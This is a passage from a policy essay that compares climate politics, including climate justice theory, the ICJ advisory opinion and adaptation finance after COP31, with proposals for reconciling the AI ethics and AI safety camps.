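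The diagram doesn't have to rank its five reasons for concern because every column uses the same scale, degrees of warming, so a policy that limits warming lowers the risk in all of them. It is much less useful to an official who must divide a fixed sum among sea walls, early warnings and research on ice sheets, and so has to rank the reasons. The columns also cover harms much less severe than the existential risks Ord writes about, since an ice sheet could collapse without bringing humanity close to extinction.

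### McLaughlin on extinction and justice

Philosophers of climate justice said even less about extinction. McLaughlin thinks this follows from how they set up the problem. They begin with a limit on acceptable damage from warming, which the philosopher Simon Caney calls the Just Target, and then argue about who should pay for the mitigation and adaptation needed to meet it. Some versions of the target forbid warming that makes inequality worse. One of the least demanding, by Darrel Moellendorf, forbids warming that sets back efforts to reduce global poverty. Warming would exceed any of these limits long before it threatened the species, so the question of extinction would never come up if everyone did their duty.

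Governments have not done their duty. Moellendorf thinks that warming above 1.5°C would be unjust, and that the world probably can't avoid it any longer without a great deal of geoengineering. McLaughlin therefore turns to "nonideal" theory, which asks what people should do when others don't comply. He considers three roles for extinction in this theory. The first two are evaluative and would help explain what is wrong with causing dangerous warming. The third is justificatory and would help show what people are permitted to do about it.

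The first evaluative role comes from Johann Frick's argument that humanity has value in itself, as a species that can reason, respond to morality and appreciate art. Polluters who risk causing human extinction would then commit a wrong beyond the suffering they cause. McLaughlin doubts that this adds much, because any warming severe enough to threaten extinction would also cause enough suffering to give people overwhelming reason to prevent it. He also worries about treating humanity as one thing with one set of achievements. A list that singles out rational thought and scientific knowledge may reflect one culture's idea of progress, and climate justice writers are mostly concerned with how some groups of people have treated others.

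The second role comes from Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so humanity will die out peacefully when the people now alive have died. He thinks most of them would find their work and pleasures meaningless. If he is right, polluters who endanger humanity's future also harm living people by weakening their ability to value their own lives.

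McLaughlin tests Scheffler's prediction of general apathy against evidence about people who expect catastrophe. He cites a 2021 survey by Caroline Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Although 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed", the survey found a great deal of fear and anger but not general apathy. The test is imperfect, since people can agree with a gloomy statement without being certain of it, and young people also fear for themselves and their families. McLaughlin does not rule out the idea, but it depends on a psychological effect that nobody has clearly observed.

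He finds the third role the most promising. It requires only the ordinary idea that the size of a threat affects what people may do to stop it, not a theory of humanity's value or a prediction about despair. Activists already reason this way. Andreas Malm, who defends sabotage of fossil fuel equipment, says that property rights must be weighed against something that "must tend towards the infinite". In practice, Malm's proposals are fairly modest, such as letting down the tyres of large cars and leaving the owner a note.

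McLaughlin sees a difficulty with this role too. Many philosophers already accept that people facing serious injustice may break the law, evade arrest and damage property, and warming is a serious injustice even if humanity is certain to survive it. An appeal to extinction therefore adds something only if it justifies more than injustice already does. That step is dangerous because giving extinction infinite weight would justify anything, as infinite weight does in Pascal's wager. McLaughlin says that an appeal to extinction can look like "a blank cheque". Militant tactics may also drive away the many moderate supporters that movements usually need, though he thinks the evidence is unsettled. He leaves it to other philosophers to say which acts the danger would permit.

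### Hulme's objection to emergencies

Mike Hulme, the geographer who agreed with Gates that climate change is "not existential", argues in *Climate emergency politics is dangerous* (2019) that declaring an emergency narrows politics. People start to judge every policy by its effect on emissions, under a deadline, and pay less attention to poverty, health or democratic consent. An emergency also suggests exceptional measures followed by a return to normal, but people will have to live with a changing climate for centuries. In his book *Climate Change Isn't Everything* (2023), Hulme calls the habit of explaining and judging everything through climate "climatism".

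Events in Britain partly support his argument. In May 2019 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and in June it approved a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, a change to the whole economy, after only about 90 minutes of debate and without a vote. But the government used an ordinary procedure under an existing law, and British politicians have argued about the costs of net zero ever since.

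Hulme's objection applies less well to the islands, because their talk of survival widened the agenda. Their governments campaigned for the 1.5°C limit and also demanded money for adaptation and losses. Whyte's examples of injustice justified by a crisis involve powerful governments and companies, which can act on their own declarations, whereas Vanuatu has to persuade others because it can't force them to act.

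His warning about deadlines has become more relevant, though. If a campaign tells people that survival depends on staying below 1.5°C, they may conclude that all is lost when the world passes it. India Today NE reports that governments at COP30 in 2025 conceded for the first time in a negotiated text that warming would probably exceed 1.5°C, and that the text urged them to limit how far and for how long. That is sensible because each tenth of a degree still matters, but a campaign that used the slogan "1.5 to stay alive" would find it hard to switch to a higher number.

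### The court opinion

Vanuatu later raised the question of responsibility again, this time through the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court. A group of Pacific law students began a campaign in 2019 to take climate change to the court. Vanuatu's government took up the idea, and in March 2023 the General Assembly asked the court what international law requires states to do about climate change. The judges gave a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025.

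The judges found that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, under the climate treaties, human rights law and the general rules that bind all states. They treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal governments had agreed on. A state that breaches its duties must stop, and may owe full reparation, including compensation, to states it has injured. The judges also rejected the argument that the climate treaties replace the general law of responsibility, so the sentence the United States had secured in Paris does not settle whether states can owe reparation. They said that a state would not necessarily cease to exist if the sea covered its land.

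The opinion combines the language of existential risk and climate justice more closely than any earlier official text. It describes climate change as an "urgent and existential threat" and also sets out what those who cause it may owe to those already harmed. The judges could say that an island could claim for its losses without having to decide whether warming could end humanity.

The advisory opinion has limited effect because it doesn't bind states, and because a country seeking compensation would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between another state's wrongful conduct and its own damage, which is hard to prove for a single flood. AFP reports that developing countries and legal experts now argue that rich countries should be obliged to provide aid after climate disasters. Contributions are still voluntary.

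### The money

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published the latest figures in its *Adaptation Gap Report 2026*. According to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered*, it estimates that developing countries will need $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt, or $420 billion after inflation. Rich countries provided $28.2 billion in public money in 2024, less than a tenth of the lower figure. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, said in Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) that the world could not cope with the present climate, "never mind what overshoot of 1.5°C will bring".

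The amounts also overstate the donors' generosity. Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026) reports that loans made up 55% of adaptation finance in 2024, and that about half of the lending was on commercial terms. A poor country that borrows to build a sea wall must repay the loan with interest, even though others caused most of the warming. UNEP examined 111 investments by 13 funds and found that only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale.

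COP30 called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035, but negotiators had removed the baseline year from the text, so nobody knows which figure to triple. Tripling the 2024 amount would give about $85 billion a year. In Glasgow in 2021, governments had promised to reach about $40 billion a year by 2025, and tripling that would give $120 billion. The choice of baseline therefore changes the target by up to $35 billion a year. Even $120 billion would cover only 29% of the need after inflation.

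It isn't yet clear whether donors kept the Glasgow promise. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected that they would miss it on current trends, while the 2026 edition says they could still meet it because development banks probably lent much more in 2025. To meet it, total finance would have had to rise by at least a quarter in one year.

COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, was supposed to settle the baseline for the tripling pledge, but the talks ran two days over and ended without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final text, which had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Governments also did not decide on a proposed $120 billion adaptation target. The tripling pledge still stands, but Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without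 climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) explains that it has no agreed starting point or clear way to track progress.

The exposed countries wanted different things. The Marshall Islands, which had done so much for the 1.5°C limit, objected to a text that left out fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for Third World Network, says many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance, and blames the EU for insisting on fossil fuel language. Turkish sources in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* say Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels before the EU raised objections about trade. Each account comes from a side with a reason to blame someone else, but they suggest that governments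 can agree that mitigation and adaptation both matter and still disagree about which to give up in the last hours of a negotiation.

Smaller decisions did pass. Governments agreed to improve the indicators they use to measure adaptation and moved the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, fully under the Paris Agreement. Ferris reports in *Cop31 collapse leaves vulnerable countries facing grim El Nino consequences, charity warns* that donors pledged $50.2 million to the fund, about 4% of its $1.2 billion target for 2026–29.

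Loss and damage has received the least money. By COP31, rich countries had pledged $822 million to the new fund, and 119 developing countries had submitted 176 requests totalling $2.8 billion. AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) reports that the fund had paid out nothing so far and that its board had postponed its first awards, worth $92 million, until December. According to Third World Network, one board member complained in July that countries still hadn't fully paid what they promised in 2023.

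The UN's Loss and Damage Fund faced its first real test after a mass of ice and rock fell into a valley in Nepal on 26 August 2026, causing a flood that killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. Scientists disagree about how much warming contributed. Nepal asked for help within a week. In October, after pressure from developing countries, the fund's board held its first emergency meeting and set aside $20 million, which is the most it allows for one request but less than 0.5% of what Nepal's government expects reconstruction to cost. Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million* reports that Nepal still had to apply formally.

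At Antalya, developing countries tried to get faster payments after disasters written into the fund's instructions. Hong reports that the chairs of the talks removed the explicit reference because governments were too far apart to agree, and that the final text also dropped a line on the importance of adequate and predictable resources. Vanuatu asked for compensation in 1991. Such demands eventually led to recognition and a fund, but the fund had not paid any country by the time COP31 opened 35 years later.

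## Proposals for joining the two AI camps

Vanuatu could press its demand for 35 years because governments meet every year under one climate convention, where even the smallest country has a seat. The two AI camps have no comparable place to bargain. Most proposals for joining them come from academics, who ask researchers to change how they talk, whom they ally with or how they divide the work. Some of the people these academics hope to bring together have refused.

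### Replacing the labels

One proposal is to change the vocabulary. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the words "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions about a piece of research:

- **Capabilities:** does it concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it look at immediate effects or at effects far in the future?
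- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it cover effects of every size or mainly the largest?

Each answer falls somewhere on a scale. Applying the questions roughly to four cases shows how far the answers can come apart.

| Case | How advanced is the AI? | When do the effects come? | How certain are they? | How large are they? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
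| The Dutch benefits model | Simple | At once, and for years afterwards | Documented | Tens of thousands of families |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Among the most capable today | At once | Documented | One company |
| A surveillance state that nobody can remove | Existing tools may be enough | Over generations | Partly speculative | A country or more |
| An AI takeover | More capable than today's | Within years or decades, then permanently | Disputed | Everyone |

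The surveillance state doesn't fit either label. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two-way division has led researchers to neglect such cases, in which current technology has very long-lasting effects. They ask, for example, whether injustice caused by today's algorithms could make inequality irreversible.

They also show how the labels cause misunderstandings. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence being close. The real disagreement was over whether work on the danger was important and useful yet.

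Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to say which dimension they mean, state the assumptions behind their priorities and find out why other people's differ. This would take very little effort and prevent some pointless arguments. But they acknowledge that people would still disagree about moral questions, such as whether to help the worst-off first, and about how fast AI will improve. Two people could agree on every cell of the table and still want to spend the same grant on different rows. Many writers have since replaced "near-term" and "long-term" with "ethics" and "safety", which divide people just as sharply.

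### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) tries to get round these disagreements instead of clarifying them. It borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. The paper's best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the preparations, reported that supporters of opposing ideologies agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

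Stix and Maas suggest four subjects on which the AI camps could make such agreements:

- **Publishing research.** One camp worries about criminals using new methods against vulnerable people, the other about the eventual open release of very powerful systems. Both could support more caution before publication.
- **Military AI.** Activists and lawyers concerned with present wars had already worked on this with the Future of Life Institute.
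- **Disinformation.** False images damage elections now, and a public that can't agree on facts will deal badly with later dangers.
- **Manipulation and surveillance.** These threaten people's independence now, and could one day let a single generation fix its values on all later ones.

The proposals assume that researchers influence governments more when they present a united front, and cite three episodes as support. A public quarrel in 2003 reduced the debate over nanotechnology to a caricature. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on shared standards for experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them.

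Three selected episodes can't establish a general rule, and the Asilomar case differs from AI because the biologists were setting rules for their own laboratories. Most members of the two AI camps don't control the companies they want to restrain, so agreeing with each other wouldn't be enough.

Stix and Maas name three weaknesses in their own proposal. People who never discussed their reasons may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly. A quick deal on one policy can also cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to prefer a better policy. And if the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", they hide their differences without gaining a policy. To avoid this, agreements should name concrete measures, such as a certificate that requires particular safety tests.

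### The campaign for state laws

A US budget bill tested this kind of agreement in 2025. The bill, which the House of Representatives passed on 22 May, would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This threatened rules on hiring software and political deepfakes as well as proposed rules for the most powerful models, so people with very different worries had the same reason to oppose it.

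Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the ban, as did 17 Republican governors and more than 100 organisations, including Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. Civil rights groups, trade unions, musicians and child-safety campaigners opposed it, as did the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth-led group that had backed California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic criticised the ban in the New York Times, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attacked it from the populist right.

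Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, tried to save it by offering concessions to some of its opponents. In late June he and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on copying artists' voices. Critics said the exemptions were too weak, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

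That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. State officials defending their own powers probably mattered more than either AI camp. Still, the campaign was close to what Stix and Maas had proposed, because its members shared one specific goal and did not have to agree on why AI needed rules.

It was also an easy case, because the campaigners only had to keep a provision out of a bill. Each group could still seek its own state laws afterwards, and none had to give up anything for the others. President Trump renewed the attack on state AI laws in December 2025, when he directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge them in court.

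The Great American AI Act is a later, harder test. It is a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. As Leicht describes it in *The Flood*, the bill would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and increase funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI.

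Someone worried mainly about loss of control might reasonably accept that exchange. An AI ethics researcher could see it as the safety camp giving up other people's protections to get its own rules, especially if the final text overrode state laws on biased hiring software. The 2025 agreement did not cover this question, so it is the kind of point where Stix and Maas expect an agreement to break down.

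### One list of risks

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) want the AI camps to adopt the methods companies routinely use to prepare for very different kinds of danger. Their main tool is a risk matrix, a chart that places each danger by its likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate extinction by runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, bias as extremely likely but lower in overall impact, and the environmental effects of data centres as likely, with a medium or low impact.

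Two principles then guide what to do. Under *proportionality*, the effort spent on a risk should match its size. Under *alignment*, which here does not refer to AI systems' goals, responses to different risks should fit together. Sætra and Danaher imagine a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business can survive in the long run. A sensible board would prevent the spills and also start changing the business.

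A company can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. Sceptics could likewise acknowledge the risk of extinction but choose to tolerate it for now. That choice is easier to discuss than whether anyone should mention the risk.

The proposal is weakest in comparing the two AI camps to two executives at a company. The executives share a budget and a board that can divide it and overrule them, while the AI camps have neither. The camps also disagree about the likelihood of extinction, which Sætra and Danaher consider low and Hinton puts at 10 to 20%.

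The matrix also does not show who is harmed. A danger that falls entirely on a small minority gets a low impact score even if it ruins their lives. Climate justice writers make the same complaint about Ord's ranking. Adding distribution as a third dimension would help, and the IPCC's five reasons for concern already include it.

Sætra and Danaher recognise that many critics will reject the method. These critics think choosing which risks to measure is already a political act, because it favours some people's picture of the future. Sætra and Danaher ask both sides to distinguish the size of a risk from the political effects of talking about it, but people who think the two are inseparable will see that request as taking a side.

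### The European Union's timetable

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of harm. It bans some practices and sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for and reduce systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of these risks.

Both camps helped bring about those rules for general-purpose models. Earlier drafts focused on where an organisation uses an AI system, an approach Sætra and Danaher thought insufficient. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, called in 2023 for the law to cover general-purpose AI, and the Future of Life Institute also lobbied for this.

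The two sets of duties then moved apart.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| European Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and welfare | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

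The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, mainly because companies lacked the tools to comply. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that explain what the law requires, many governments were slow to appoint supervisors, and the Commission's own guidance was behind schedule. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for European companies, which had complained that regulation was holding them back. More than 40 of them had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the American government was pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules.

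The companies also wanted a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, but the Commission refused. Those rules apply to a small number of developers, and outside experts wrote a code of practice for them in under a year. The high-risk rules cover thousands of products in many industries, with supervisors in 27 countries. That difference explains the order at least as well as any preference for distant dangers.

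The delay still harms the people whom AI ethics researchers want to protect. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their makers change them significantly, so a later start exempts more systems. Meanwhile, job applicants can use existing laws on discrimination and data protection, like the one under which the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority. The amending law also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which shows that legislators can act quickly on a present harm when the rule is simple.

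### Bridges and alliances

Bristow and colleagues suspect that the problem is partly social. When people sort themselves into two groups, each caricatures the other more easily, and fewer members are willing to say when an opponent is right. Because the subject is so sensitive, Bristow and colleagues withheld the names of everyone who had commented on their drafts, along with some of their references.

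Five remedies have been proposed for the split between the two AI camps. Governments and other institutions would give different concerns to different teams. Researchers would work on joint projects and test disputed claims. Individuals would become "surprising validators", who admit when the other side is right or their own side is wrong. The public would have more say over AI, for example through citizens' assemblies.

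Testing disputed claims can improve the argument between the two camps without ending it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave little support to the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms, yet critics repeated it almost unchanged in September 2026.

The two camps might do better to begin by quoting each other honestly. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres quoted Hinton's statement that an AI takeover is a more serious threat than bias, but cut the last 14 words, in which he says that bias and discrimination need urgent attention. A reader of the shortened version would think Hinton didn't care about either. A surprising validator on the AI ethics side could have restored the words without accepting any of Hinton's views on extinction.

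Häggström proposes that AI ethics and AI safety ally against a third group, the accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that regulation will delay AI's benefits. He prefers this alliance because both camps want companies to proceed more carefully, but he points out that any two of the three groups can combine against the other. In a public debate in June 2023, for example, Melanie Mitchell, a critic of extinction warnings, argued alongside the accelerationist Yann LeCun against two people from the safety camp.

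He also asks safety advocates, his own camp, to make a concession by relying less on arguments about trillions of future people and simply saying that AI might kill their listeners within years. That would remove one moral objection to their case, but it would make no difference to someone who thinks the prediction is false.

A common opponent may be the strongest of these incentives. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a political fund called Leading the Future, which supports pro-AI candidates and runs campaigns against people who want regulation. The fund could target both a candidate who wants audits of hiring software and one who wants tests for loss of control.

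### Why some critics refuse

All these proposals assume that the two camps belong to one community and have drifted apart. Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", rejected that history in her 2023 essay *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, arguing that the camps were never one community. Research on the harm done by computer systems developed separately, and was well established before most people had heard of AI safety. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, for example, published a paper on bias in computer systems in 1996.

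Sætra and Danaher report that Bender calls people worried about extinction "johnny-come-latelys" who overlook work on AI systems already in use and are "not natural allies" of those who do it. Fear of uncontrollable machines goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines pursuing a purpose we did not really intend. But Bender is right that many people came late to the study of systems already in use. Asking both groups to repair a broken relationship assumes that the newcomers were part of that field from the start.

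Her more recent work gives another reason to refuse. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and traces how people have used the idea to allocate resources. If she is right, a welfare department's scoring program and a chatbot have little in common except a label that suits the companies selling them, and a joint field of "AI risk" would strengthen that label. Still, a law can cover two unrelated technologies, as food safety law covers both meat and milk, so this objection applies more to shared research programmes than to shared legislation.

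Torres rejects an alliance because of the AI safety camp's motives. According to Häggström, Torres believes that AI safety and accelerationism have the same roots in techno-optimistic movements, and that people who now want to slow AI down will rejoin the race as soon as they think they can control the result. Häggström concedes that the heads of the leading companies fit this description, since they signed the extinction statement and kept racing. The prediction may be true of others too. But an alliance to pass a law giving independent inspectors access to AI companies need not last until someone solves the control problem, because the law would remain in force after the allies split.

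Other AI ethics researchers fear that in a joint movement the safety camp, which they see as richer and better organised, would choose the priorities and reduce work on discrimination to a minor topic. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that the safety camp is more coordinated and better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs, though its members dispute that it has more resources.

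The imbalance may soon grow. Leicht expects many employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich as those companies go public, and many of them care deeply about AI safety. He says only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to use this money, and that these mostly think alike. He wants donors to support a wider range of groups, partly because too much visible spending from one narrow source would provoke a backlash. If donors followed that advice, AI ethics groups might benefit, but they would depend on money from the companies they criticise.

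Bristow and colleagues think that only a minority refuse outright to cooperate and that many people would cooperate if they got something in return. Some AI ethics researchers want the safety camp to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Safety advocates could admit this without changing their estimates of the danger, so it seems an easy way to earn some trust.

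### The change of name in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest case of a body dropping part of its work. Its founding document, from November 2023, said it would study harm to society as well as misuse and loss of control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute and removed bias from its focus, presenting the change as part of a plan to protect national security and help the economy grow.

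Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected to the explicit removal of bias from the AI institute's remit. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI institute, said its focus had been on security from the start. Both could be right, because bias could have been a small part of the institute's work and still have lost its only specialist team.

The decision supports the fear of absorption, but it isn't evidence that the AI safety camp was the cause, since neither camp had publicly campaigned for it. The institute also continued some work on harm to ordinary users, including work on how much people rely on chatbots for emotional support.

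Bristow and colleagues' first remedy was to give different concerns to different teams, and Britain could have done that by moving the work on bias elsewhere. Ministers did not set up a new body for it, although the existing equality and data protection regulators kept their duties. Ten months later, the public only learned from tests by the National Physical Laboratory how badly police facial recognition performed on black women. A separate body can do this work well, but only if someone commissions the work and publishes the results.

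### A broad or narrow safety movement

People in AI safety have their own doubts about joining forces. They have to choose between a small movement that talks only about losing control of AI and a large one that also campaigns on jobs, children and data centres.

Opinion polls support the case for the large movement. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between concern and salience. Many people express concern about AI when asked, but in Gallup's polls only about half a percent name it or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of them are thinking of something local, such as a new data centre. A movement that relied on voters who put extinction first would therefore be very small.

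One proposal is to organise the work around resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand shocks. Its supporters argue that AI amplifies existing weaknesses, so they object to treating engineered disease as a problem for alignment researchers to solve inside the model. They want governments to strengthen public health and computer security instead. The insurance market Lloyd's already excludes severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can pay. A hospital that can keep working without its network is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or a swarm of AI agents.

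Both camps could support many resilience measures without agreeing on how likely extinction is. But these measures would require a lot from governments, which have neglected even pandemic preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor think voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation. Resilience also does little for an applicant rejected by biased software. And someone who expects a superintelligent opponent won't believe that better hospitals are enough.

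Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues more bluntly for a larger movement. Written after a violent attack that the campaign group PauseAI condemned, it suggests that a technical community raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. On this view, a narrow movement is both weak and dangerous, because frightened people outside it have nothing useful to do.

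The main argument for keeping a narrow focus is that time is short. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, the podcast host Liron Shapira, who fears an AI catastrophe, doubts that incremental laws and data-centre protests will lead to action quickly enough.

Shapira's guests, Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, are conservative organisers who are bringing Republicans, parents and faith leaders into the campaign. They reply that building this coalition is a necessary step towards regulating superintelligence.

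Another worry is that combining the two camps' demands could dilute them. A politician who receives a long list can grant the easiest demand, perhaps a rule about chatbots for children, and claim to have dealt with AI. Environmentalists once had a similar fear about adaptation, but later studies did not support it. The danger is greater when legislators bargain over a single bill, because they have to drop something to get it passed.

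A safety group can limit that danger by deciding in advance which demand it won't give up and telling its allies. If AI ethics groups did the same, each side would know when to expect the other to leave the alliance.

### What carries over from climate politics

The most useful lesson from climate policy is to keep goals separate, as the Paris Agreement does, and to give each its own budget. For AI, this would mean one team and budget for discrimination and another for loss of control, each with its own published targets. Separation would have made the British decision more visible, since ministers would have had to abolish a budget instead of narrowing a remit. A separate budget wouldn't guarantee enough money, as the loss and damage fund shows.

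Assessing risks without one combined score also carries over to AI. A report could describe wrongful decisions, effects on work, concentration of power and loss of control in separate columns, with the strength of the evidence for each. Readers could see that the evidence for discrimination is strong and the evidence for a takeover is disputed, without anyone having to weigh false arrests against a small chance of extinction.

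The AI columns, though, would lack a common scale like the IPCC's degrees of warming. The closest equivalent is the computing power used to train a model, which the EU uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. That measure would have missed the Dutch benefits model. Officials would have to choose separate measures for each column and decide how to divide the money.

Seats for affected people are harder to copy in AI governance. Islanders have governments that can vote at the United Nations and hold up a text that ignores them. Parents whom an algorithm falsely accuses of fraud are scattered among other citizens, and often their own government harmed them. Kenyan data workers have a government, but it has to consider investment from foreign technology companies.

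Citizens' assemblies are a partial substitute. Bristow and colleagues list several, including a German citizens' jury on AI research and projects that OpenAI and Meta paid for or ran. Assembly members can only advise, and a company can ignore a panel it organised itself. A stronger version would give organisations of benefit claimants, workers or people misidentified by the police permanent seats on the bodies that approve AI systems. These organisations would have the right to see test results and demand a public answer to their objections.

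AI also has no single negotiation like the one that let countries exposed to climate change trade one demand for another. The United Nations General Assembly created a yearly dialogue on AI governance in 2025, but governments don't negotiate binding rules there. National parliaments, courts and companies make most decisions about AI, so the two camps have to reach any agreement again in each place.

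Finally, people in climate politics had decades, though warming continued while governments argued. Many people in AI safety think they have less than ten years, and the families in the Dutch scandal had lost their money before any inquiry began.
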